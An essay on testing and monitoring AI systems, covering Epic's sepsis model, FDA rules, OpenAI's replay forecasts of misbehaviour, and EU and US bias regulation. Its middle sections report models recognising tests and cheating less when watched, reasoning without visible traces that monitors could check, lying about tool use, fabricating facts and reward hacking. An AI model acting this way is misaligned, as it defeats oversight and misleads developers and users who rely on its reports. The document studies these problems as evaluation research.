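Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes the records software used by more than half of US hospitals, released a model to warn of sepsis. The model processes a patient's records about every 15 minutes and gives a risk score from 0 to 100. The hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

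Epic tested its sepsis model at three sites and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested a model that hundreds of hospitals were already using. It checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model raised alerts for 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The flagged patients included only 183 with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with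 antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped most.

Karandeep Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's results differed from his team's because the two had defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases partly from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. Singh's team used a definition closer to the government's and left out scores that came too late to be useful. As with the health-cost algorithm, Epic had tested its model against a poor stand-in for what doctors needed to know.

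Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) later measured how much the model depended on what doctors already suspected. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, they used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and varied which predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
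| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before clinicians ordered related tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a related test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already acted. Some of the fall in the table is expected, since less information is available about a patient early in a stay. But with an AUC of 0.47, the model was no better than chance at that stage. Epic replied that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and published evidence that patients benefited, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

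The problem extended beyond Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering more than 900,000 patients or hospital stays and found an average AUC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals.

The fault was already present at launch. Epic could have checked the model's predictions against a better definition of sepsis before release, and each hospital could have run the model silently on its own patients before turning on the alerts. Oversight after launch found the fault three years late, and only because a hospital with its own researchers looked for it.

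### What happened after the sepsis study

In August 2022, Epic released a new version to customers that used an international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic said it had begun the work in February 2021 (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports both dates). The 2021 study was published four months after that, so it cannot have prompted the work, but the criticism may still have influenced the result.

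*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. The new version did better at every site than the old one, which ran in the background for comparison. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the new version would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

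| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more cases. A good result at one hospital therefore cannot replace a test at another. The researchers also compared performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those expected from how common sepsis was in each group.

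Testing a tool already in use also has a weakness, because the tool's alerts can affect the results. An alert may lead a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and the researchers identified sepsis partly by those orders. The alert could therefore make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis, so that the prediction appears correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

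By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version. But more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one, four years after the first Michigan study.

### Tools that write and converse

Hospitals now also use AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a conversation with a patient. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collects staff feedback on its scribe, including written comments, the scribe's text and the staff's edits. As an illustration, not a measured error rate, they suggest that pooled reports could reveal that a scribe tends to make mistakes when a patient has to take medicine on a schedule. The hospital could then tell the developer about the pattern and warn its doctors in the meantime.

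Feedback from doctors works well for AI scribes because the doctor heard the conversation and can spot mistakes in the notes. A hospital could also look for bias by comparing how much doctors edit notes about different groups of patients, such as native and non-native speakers. It would have to check a sample of notes against recordings, because busy doctors may leave errors in place, which would make unedited notes look accurate.

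Patients who ask a chatbot about their symptoms are less able to give feedback, because they may not know if it has failed to mention a sign that they need urgent care. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) consider complaints unlikely to be enough for monitoring generative AI in health. They also note that people change what they ask as they get used to a model, so tests written before launch become less realistic. The researchers, most of whom work for Google, recommend combining question banks, automated grading and expert review before and after release. They do not report how many more faults this proposed framework would catch.

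### Approving future changes in advance

A developer can give the FDA a predetermined change control plan, which states what changes the developer intends to make to its device and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application each time.

For example, a developer of software that finds tumours might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The developer could promise to release an update only if the software still finds at least 90% of tumours in a fixed set of test images, and at least 88% in each sex and age group. Comparing each version only with the previous one would let small losses add up, as with the job advert alarms.

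These plans are still uncommon. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (17%) had one. The plans cover only changes the developer makes. If the patients change but the software doesn't, a plan will not trigger a test unless it also includes regular monitoring.

In 2025 draft guidance quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, the FDA wrote that developers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". Such monitoring goes further than waiting for injuries and malfunctions, but draft guidance does not bind developers.

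In January 2026, the FDA loosened some of its oversight by revising its guidance on clinical decision support, software that advises doctors. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) explains that the agency will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a doctor. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that software outside the legal definition of a device is not subject to the FDA's requirements before or after launch.

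Urgent alarms, including those for sepsis, still count as devices under the FDA's revised guidance, according to CITI Program, a training organisation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental shift towards deregulation. Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced that the agency was developing a new framework for AI, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026).

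### What applies to chatbots and hiring tools?

The Michigan researchers could count missed cases because a hospital keeps treating and testing patients whether or not the model raises an alert. Employers and chatbot companies usually have no such record of outcomes, so they could not easily do a similar study, even with complete access to the software.

Medical records are also an imperfect standard for judging a model's errors. Wong and colleagues counted sepsis only in patients who received blood or other cultures and antibiotics, so their figures exclude anyone whose sepsis doctors never recognised or treated. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, comparing error rates could understate the bias against that group.

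The recall rates do not apply to chatbots or hiring tools, because so many recalls involved physical machines and no agency keeps a comparable list for other AI systems. Single-event reports have the same weakness for these systems as for medical AI, because comparing groups requires data on more than one case. A rejected applicant's complaint does not show how other applicants fared, just as a report of one missed tumour does not show how other patients fared.

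The differences between hospitals also matter to employers, because a hiring tool's scores may mean different things for nurses and engineers, or in two cities, just as a sepsis score of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to a score of 37 at Emory.

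## Can tests before launch reproduce real use?

Hospitals can test a sepsis model silently, because a score that nobody sees doesn't affect patients' care. A chatbot is harder to test this way, because what a user writes next depends on the chatbot's last reply. A developer can replay old conversations with the new model, have another model play the user, or release the new model to a few people first. Replay is useful for predicting how a model will respond to messages that people really send. It is less able to detect bias that grows as a user and a model respond to each other, and the version of replay that OpenAI published does not compare groups of users.

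### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts behaviour in real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, makes that doubtful. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) gave GPT-5.2 full transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. For each kind of standard test, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

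Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In tests for deception, cheating and similar faults, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of tests. In real conversations, the figure was 0.018%.

OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced some test results, but it does not always make a model look better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test did not significantly change its results, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. A model that guesses the wrong purpose might therefore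 fail a test of something it does well in practice.

A newer model reacted more strongly to being told it was in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. Peralice calls these results very tentative, and the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so they don't clearly contradict Hsu and Arnesen. But a developer who saw only the 7% figure would have underestimated the rate of cheating without the line almost fivefold.

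Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to near the American level within a few months.

These experiments did not measure bias between groups. A counterfactual test may be harder for a model to recognise than a coding exam, because the model can assess each application without seeing the other one in the pair. It could still detect that a résumé looks invented and assess it more carefully than a real one.

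The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has found related problems with monitoring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that a monitor typically reviews an agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent uses to plan them. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

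Models can now do more without writing their reasoning down. According to ifeng's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored, which could distort checks after launch as well as before.

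### Replaying real conversations

A developer can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real use. OpenAI's deployment simulation does this, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes it among the company's ways of studying models. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and choose one user message in each. They keep everything up to that message and discard the rest.
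2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. A grading model, with fixed instructions, checks each reply for the misbehaviours on the list. The share of replies it marks as bad is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers use the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

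For example, if someone sends ten messages about planning to resign, the new model might answer the tenth after reading the old model's replies to the first nine.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. All the conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers removed identifying details. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, so the forecasts may not hold for those.

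Replaying conversations greatly reduced the problem of models recognizing tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

### How good were the forecasts?

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know at least whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with an older OpenAI method, a set of hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods cover nine categories of banned content. Across three releases, the real rate in one of these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

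Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism. Neither the old nor the new model gave bad replies to the hard prompts on that topic, so the prompts predicted no change. Without extremism, replay scores 9 out of 10 and the hard prompts score 7 out of 10, so replay's advantage is much smaller.

Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's forecasts were typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, but some were much further off. These are six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4:

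| Bad replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools, such as inventing search results, almost exactly. Its worst forecast, 21 times too low, was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. If OpenAI had assumed that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2, its forecast would have been only about three times too low.

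Replay did better than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. Of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its estimate was closer in 8. But a developer can't know before release which categories will change that much.

A developer could instead look for the largest differences between the forecasts and the current rates. The forecasts implied at least a 1.5-fold change from GPT-5.2's actual rates in eight categories, but the rate moved in the predicted direction in only five. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the forecast implied a fall and the rate rose. Comparing replays of the new and old models is safer because errors that affect both partly cancel. The result of 12 out of 13 comes from that kind of comparison.

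Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, and these did not significantly beat either the hard prompts or the assumption of no change. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts after the release, but before looking at the results. The new forecasts beat the hard prompts, though the advantage was only just significant (p = 0.047) after the researchers corrected an error that had made the hard prompts look worse. Replay has therefore not yet been shown to predict better than either alternative when the forecasts are made entirely before a launch.

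Most of the largest errors seem fixable. To find their source, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the model and the users' messages were the same, any remaining difference from reality had to come from a poor imitation of the product, such as tools that behaved differently. With a perfect imitation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since changed.

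OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. It recommends continuing to search for such rare failures with tests designed to provoke them.

### A version for outsiders

Outside auditors don't have access to recent ChatGPT conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried replay with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its participants got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their chats. The researchers had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in the new replies with the models' rates in real use.

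For the three models that Williams and colleagues analysed, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An auditor could use WildChat to look for large problems, but not to choose between two similar models.

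WildChat is particularly weak on long conversations and agents. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for deception and similar faults rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealing uncertainty roughly tripled. If models write down less of their reasoning, as AISI's results suggest they can, developers may have the same difficulty reading their own models' reasoning.

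An outsider also can't check a forecast without the developer's help, because the real rates are private. The research organisation Transluce may get a closer look. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes an agreement for Transluce staff to spend six weeks at OpenAI assessing how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (cheating to get a good score).

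### What one replayed reply leaves out

Replaying past conversations before launch can reveal some of the bias that arises through interaction with users, because the conversations include users' dialects, opinions and personal details, as well as the earlier turns of long exchanges.

But the old model wrote the earlier replies, and the test ends before the user can respond to the new one. Take a model that encourages false beliefs. Suppose that in 2% of the old model's conversations, repeated agreement has made the user certain of something false. The new model endorses the belief in 40% of those conversations, and endorses something false in 1% of the rest. Replay gives a forecast of

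$$0.02 \times 40\% + 0.98 \times 1\% \approx 1.8\%$$

The new model also flatters people more, so after release 10% of conversations reach that stage. The real rate is then

$$0.10 \times 40\% + 0.90 \times 1\% = 4.9\%$$

The forecast is nearly three times too low, even though replay measured the model's reaction to each kind of conversation correctly.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a single reply may not capture how users and models adapt to each other, but simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. Their error analysis also suggests that changes in users' conversations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had a limited effect. Adaptation may therefore matter little for most of these 20 misbehaviours when a new model resembles the last one, though it could matter more after a large change in a model's personality.

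Encouraging emotional reliance, a fault that might well build up over a conversation, was three times as common in real use as forecast. An imperfect imitation of ChatGPT may also explain this gap, so the gap is only weak evidence that adaptation was the cause.

Replay is better suited to bias that comes from retraining. When a company retrains a model on users' ratings, it can test the new model before releasing it. If it replays conversations with every version and compares each result with a fixed standard, it can also catch slow drift.

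Changes in users are harder to detect. If a careers chatbot has taught women to ask for lower salaries, the replayed conversations will contain those lower requests, and a new model that goes along with them may look helpful. Users' behaviour also changes for other reasons. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next, although changes to the product's instructions may explain part of this.

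### Comparing groups of users

None of the 20 categories measures whether a model treats some users worse than others. The closest category, hate, covers abusive or demeaning content about protected groups, but a model could produce none and still give women worse salary advice. OpenAI writes that replay could measure any property of a model in use, but comparing groups would require changing the method.

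The simplest approach would be to replay each conversation twice, with a man's name and then a woman's name in the user's stored profile. Eloundou and colleagues did this with opening messages, and replay would extend it to later ones. Researchers would have to leave out or rewrite conversations that reveal the user's sex in other ways. The old model's replies might also reflect the original name.

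The grader would have to compare the two replies instead of judging each one separately. For the careers chatbot, the researchers could extract the figure from each reply and subtract one from the other. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of £2,000, about 126 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of £500. Without pairing, the researchers would need about 4,000 replies to each sex for the same chance.

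For signs of identity that are harder to swap, such as dialect, OpenAI would have to compare real users from different groups. It would need to know each user's group, account for the groups asking different questions, and have a lot of data. Suppose a fault occurs in 100 of every 100,000 replies to men and 150 of every 100,000 replies to women. By the formula used earlier for hiring audits, detecting the difference takes about 78,000 replies to each sex, well within the 700,000 conversations OpenAI analysed for GPT-5.4. But a minority making up 2% of users would supply only 14,000 conversations, and detecting a gap of the same size would take about 47,000 from that group even if the comparison group were very large. If the fault were ten times rarer in both groups, detecting the difference would take about ten times as much data in each case.

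After release, OpenAI could repeat the name swap on new conversations and publish the result beside the forecast. This would show whether the gap had grown as people used the model.

### Simulated users

A second model can play the user and continue the conversation for as long as the tester wants. Unlike in replay, each simulated user message responds to what the model being tested has just written. The bias benchmark DyMT-ESB and OpenAI's recent tests of mental health conversations both use this method. But the simulated user may not behave like a person.

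Sheahan and Carroll provide some indirect evidence on whether tests before launch can reproduce real use. They ranked models from several companies by how often a grader found any fault in replayed WildChat conversations, then compared this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The 11 models in both rankings appeared in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

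That agreement is encouraging for comparing models' overall behavior. It doesn't show that the simulated conversations are realistic, because a tool whose simulated users were all far more gullible than real people could produce the same ranking with much higher failure rates. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be measuring a model's general quality. WildChat's short conversations are also a poor standard for judging long ones.

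A developer could test how realistic simulated users are by adapting a method that Williams and colleagues used for agents. An unreleased agent can't safely send emails or change live files in a test, so the researchers had another model imitate the responses of its tools. They showed a judging model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. With a basic imitation, the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model also had the original session, the code files and a record of past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

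The same comparison would work with real and simulated user messages. The result for tools suggests that simulated users would be more convincing if they started from real conversations. Even then, one believable message would not prove that over fifty messages a simulated user becomes dependent, loses patience or changes their mind as a person would.

An auditor could use simulated users to hold the same long conversation with a chatbot, once as a man and once as a woman. But the model playing the user has to generate each one's reactions, and these may reflect stereotypes. A difference in the outcome could then come from the simulated user instead of the chatbot.

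### Releasing to a few people first

A staged release starts with a limited group of real users, who can adapt to the model. They can also be harmed, so the company needs to be ready to withdraw it. The trial of ChatGPT's April 2025 update showed that testing with real users reveals a problem only if the company measures it.

A company can have its own staff use a model first. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after a series of incidents, then turned the failures into tests. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on those tests also made its behaviour safer in real use. Internal use is a good way to find faults in agents, but employees are unlikely to represent the public well enough to reveal how a chatbot treats different groups.

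A short stage will also miss slow changes. In the earlier job advert example, four weeks of weekly retraining would raise men's share of the showings only from 51.0% to 51.5%. If the stage covered 1% of users, those users would supply only about 1% of the data for retraining, so the feedback loop would have little effect.

A company could extend the stage, but it would have to hold back a finished product. It could also release the new version widely while keeping a randomly chosen group of users on the old one for several months. Comparing the two groups would show how the new version changes people's habits, although most of the public would already be using it.

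## How should regulators divide the work between the two?

Regulators can require a company to test an AI system before release, require it to keep measuring afterwards, or wait until someone proves harm. A short compulsory test is suited to finding large faults that exist at launch. Monitoring should be compulsory where a skew develops slowly, because the people it harms seldom know enough to complain or sue. The European Union has written both kinds of duty into law, but in 2026 it postponed the most important ones.

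### What the EU's AI Act requires

The main duties on bias in the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruitment and credit scoring, and many AI medical devices. Recruitment covers placing targeted job adverts as well as sifting applications. A chatbot that gives careers advice is probably not high-risk, since it doesn't select anyone.

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. Developers of hiring and credit tools do this themselves by reviewing their own procedures and technical documents. An outside body takes part mainly for medical devices and other products that already needed an outside check, and for some biometric systems. The Act sets no minimum impact ratio, so two developers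 whose tools have the same gap between groups could reach different verdicts.

Article 10 requires developers to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate the risk of biased feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. This would apply to a website whose advert software keeps learning from clicks on its adverts. Article 15 doesn't obviously apply to the loop that Glickman and Sharot found, in which people adopt a model's bias while the model stays the same.

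Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and to check that it still meets the requirements. Much of that data has to come from deployers, who may not have it. In Barcelona, neither the employment agency nor the software company could have monitored the whole process alone. Galdón-Clavell found that the agency did not systematically record what happened to candidates after it shortlisted them. The company did not give the agency results from any fairness tests of its own.

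### Which duties apply today?

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties on biased data, feedback loops and conformity assessment, for uses such as hiring and credit | Start on 2 December 2027 |
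| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Start on 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents | Formally in force since 2 August 2026, with little practical effect |
| Permission to use sensitive data to measure bias | In force |
| Official guidance on monitoring plans | Due by 2 September 2027 |

Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reporting, became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems*. This is consistent with A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which gives that date for any remaining provision the Omnibus did not postpone. But both articles concern high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A developer of hiring software could therefore argue that neither article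 applies to its product until December 2027.

Some products may stay exempt for longer. If a developer lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Private employers could keep using a hiring tool launched in November 2027 even as the applicants and recruiters changed. The exemption covers bias that arises without any change to the software, although ordinary discrimination law would still apply.

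### Would a gradual bias count as an incident?

Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadline ranges from two to 15 days, according to Jones Walker (2025). Breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights count as serious incidents, so unlawful discrimination can qualify.

The European Commission published draft guidance on serious AI incidents in September 2025. Under the draft, developers have to report interference with fundamental rights only if it is significant and large-scale (A&O Shearman, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, 2025). Examples include discriminatory recruitment software and credit scoring that excludes people with names from certain regions.

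A bias that grows slowly could meet this test once it is large enough. In the earlier job advert example, though, women's impact ratio falls gradually over two years, so it is hard to identify the day the skew becomes reportable. The time limit also depends on when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so a developer that never compares groups may never have to report.

According to DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025), a malfunction includes a failure to reach the performance levels in the developer's technical documentation. If the developer had promised an impact ratio of at least 0.9, a ratio of 0.88 would be a malfunction. If it had promised nothing about groups, it could more easily argue that the system was working as intended.

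Raman and colleagues argue that AI rules tend to target acute risks and neglect the aggregate effect of biased outputs. They cite the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which prioritizes serious incidents and malfunctions. As with medical devices, incident reports alone will not reveal a bias whose effects build up slowly.

### Colorado, Illinois and the large platforms

Colorado has moved away from preventing discrimination in advance. Its 2024 AI act would have required companies to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and to carry out regular impact assessments. The state replaced that act before it took effect, and *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (DLA Piper, 2026) reports that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination.

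Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Companies must tell people when software materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing. If the decision is unfavourable, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days, and the person can ask for a human review where this is commercially reasonable. Developers must tell deployers about material updates, and both must keep records for at least three years.

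The new law does not require a bias audit, and it excludes advertising, so it would not cover Facebook's job adverts. Rejected applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law, and courts will divide the fault between developer and deployer. Applicants will learn from the required explanation that software was involved, but not how it treated the other applicants. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee.

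Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced models, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law resembles California's, which focuses on severe risks from powerful models, so the Illinois audits are unlikely to show whether an employer's screening tool treats women fairly.

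The EU's Digital Services Act has for several years required independent audits, at least once a year, of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess their risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The auditor checks their compliance, and a service that gets a less than positive report has a month to set out its response.

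These audits check whether a platform has met its legal duties, not how many men and women saw a job advert. They could still become more useful for studying bias. Under the Omnibus, regulators will start with a platform's risk assessments and audits when they examine the AI systems built into it.

### Rules in advance or liability afterwards?

Economists have long studied a similar choice for other dangers. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell compared safety rules, which apply whether or not anyone gets hurt, with liability, which makes injurers pay after they cause harm. Liability works well when companies understand the risk better than regulators do, can pay for the harm and expect their victims to sue. It also costs less to administer, because courts deal only with cases where harm has occurred, while rules also apply to harmless products.

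| Shavell's condition | Large error at launch | Slow skew in use |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk? | The developer, or it could find out with a small test | Often nobody, until someone compares groups over time |
| Can the company pay? | Depends on the company and the harm | The same, but harm may build up for years first |
| Can victims trace the harm? | Often | Rarely |
| What does administration cost? | One test for each version | Repeated measurement, with data on groups |

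Tracing the harm is the clearest difference between the two cases. Suppose the careers chatbot's advice costs 10,000 women £500 each, or £5 million in total, and the company could have prevented this by spending £100,000 on monitoring. If the company cares only about money, it will pay for monitoring only if the chance of having to compensate all the women is greater than

$$\frac{£100{,}000}{£5{,}000{,}000} = 2\%$$

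Few women would sue over £500 even if they knew about the gap, so the real chance could easily be lower.

Suppose the CV screener that rejects everyone who attended a women's college costs 100 applicants £10,000 each. The total harm is only £1 million, so the same £100,000 is worth spending only if the chance of having to pay exceeds 10%. But the fault is easy to prove, and each applicant has enough at stake to consult a lawyer. Liability may therefore deter this smaller harm but not the larger one.

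Liability can also discourage a company from measuring bias when the law does not require it to, because the results could become evidence against the company. New York's employers had the same reason to withhold poor audits.

Shavell's conditions favour a compulsory rule for slow skews, but such a rule can apply after launch as well as before. A duty to monitor a live system is also a safety rule in Shavell's sense, because it applies whether or not anyone has proved harm. Liability already gives companies some reason to prevent large errors at launch. A compulsory test is still worthwhile because it is cheap, some companies could not pay for the harm they cause, and compensation cannot undo a missed diagnosis.

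Shavell concluded that rules and liability generally work best together. If following the rules protected a company from every claim, it would have no reason to do more than the rules require. The Colorado General Assembly took the same view, and complying with its new law is no defence to a discrimination claim.

### The arguments over timing

Some people want regulators to approve AI systems before release. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until their developers showed that they were safe and effective. A regulator has the most leverage before release, because the company cannot earn money from the product until it supplies the evidence. It is much harder to withdraw a system once thousands of hospitals or employers rely on it.

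Approval is only as good as the evidence behind it, and few of the AI devices that the FDA has authorised come with published comparisons between groups of patients. Even a demanding agency could not observe, before approval, a skew that takes two years of use to develop. Approval is most valuable where a single error can do irreversible harm and realistic testing is possible.

Others want auditing to continue as long as the system is in use. Galdón-Clavell points out that applicants, staff practices and software can all change between audits, so a fair result may not last. The audit also examined the whole hiring process, because small disadvantages at several stages can add up. If women are 5% less likely than men to get through each of four stages, their overall chance is about 19% lower. A regulator that checked only the stage that uses software could miss most of that gap.

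Continuous auditing requires a steady supply of good data and someone who acts on the results. New York's yearly audits often lacked both, so more frequent audits of the same kind would not have helped.

Others would regulate outcomes and leave the methods to companies. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed Colorado's 2024 act and urged legislators to strengthen civil rights law instead. It argued that people can't always identify what caused a discriminatory outcome or who was responsible. Outcome rules let companies choose the cheapest remedy and prevent them from using completed paperwork to excuse a bad result.

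Choosing the outcome is difficult. The COMPAS dispute showed that a score can satisfy one measure of fairness and fail another. A hiring tool could meet a required impact ratio by picking some candidates at random. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump criticised Colorado's 2024 act on related grounds, arguing that it might force models to produce false results to avoid affecting protected groups differently. The Chamber's point about causes also partly weakens its own proposal, because claimants too have to establish who was responsible.

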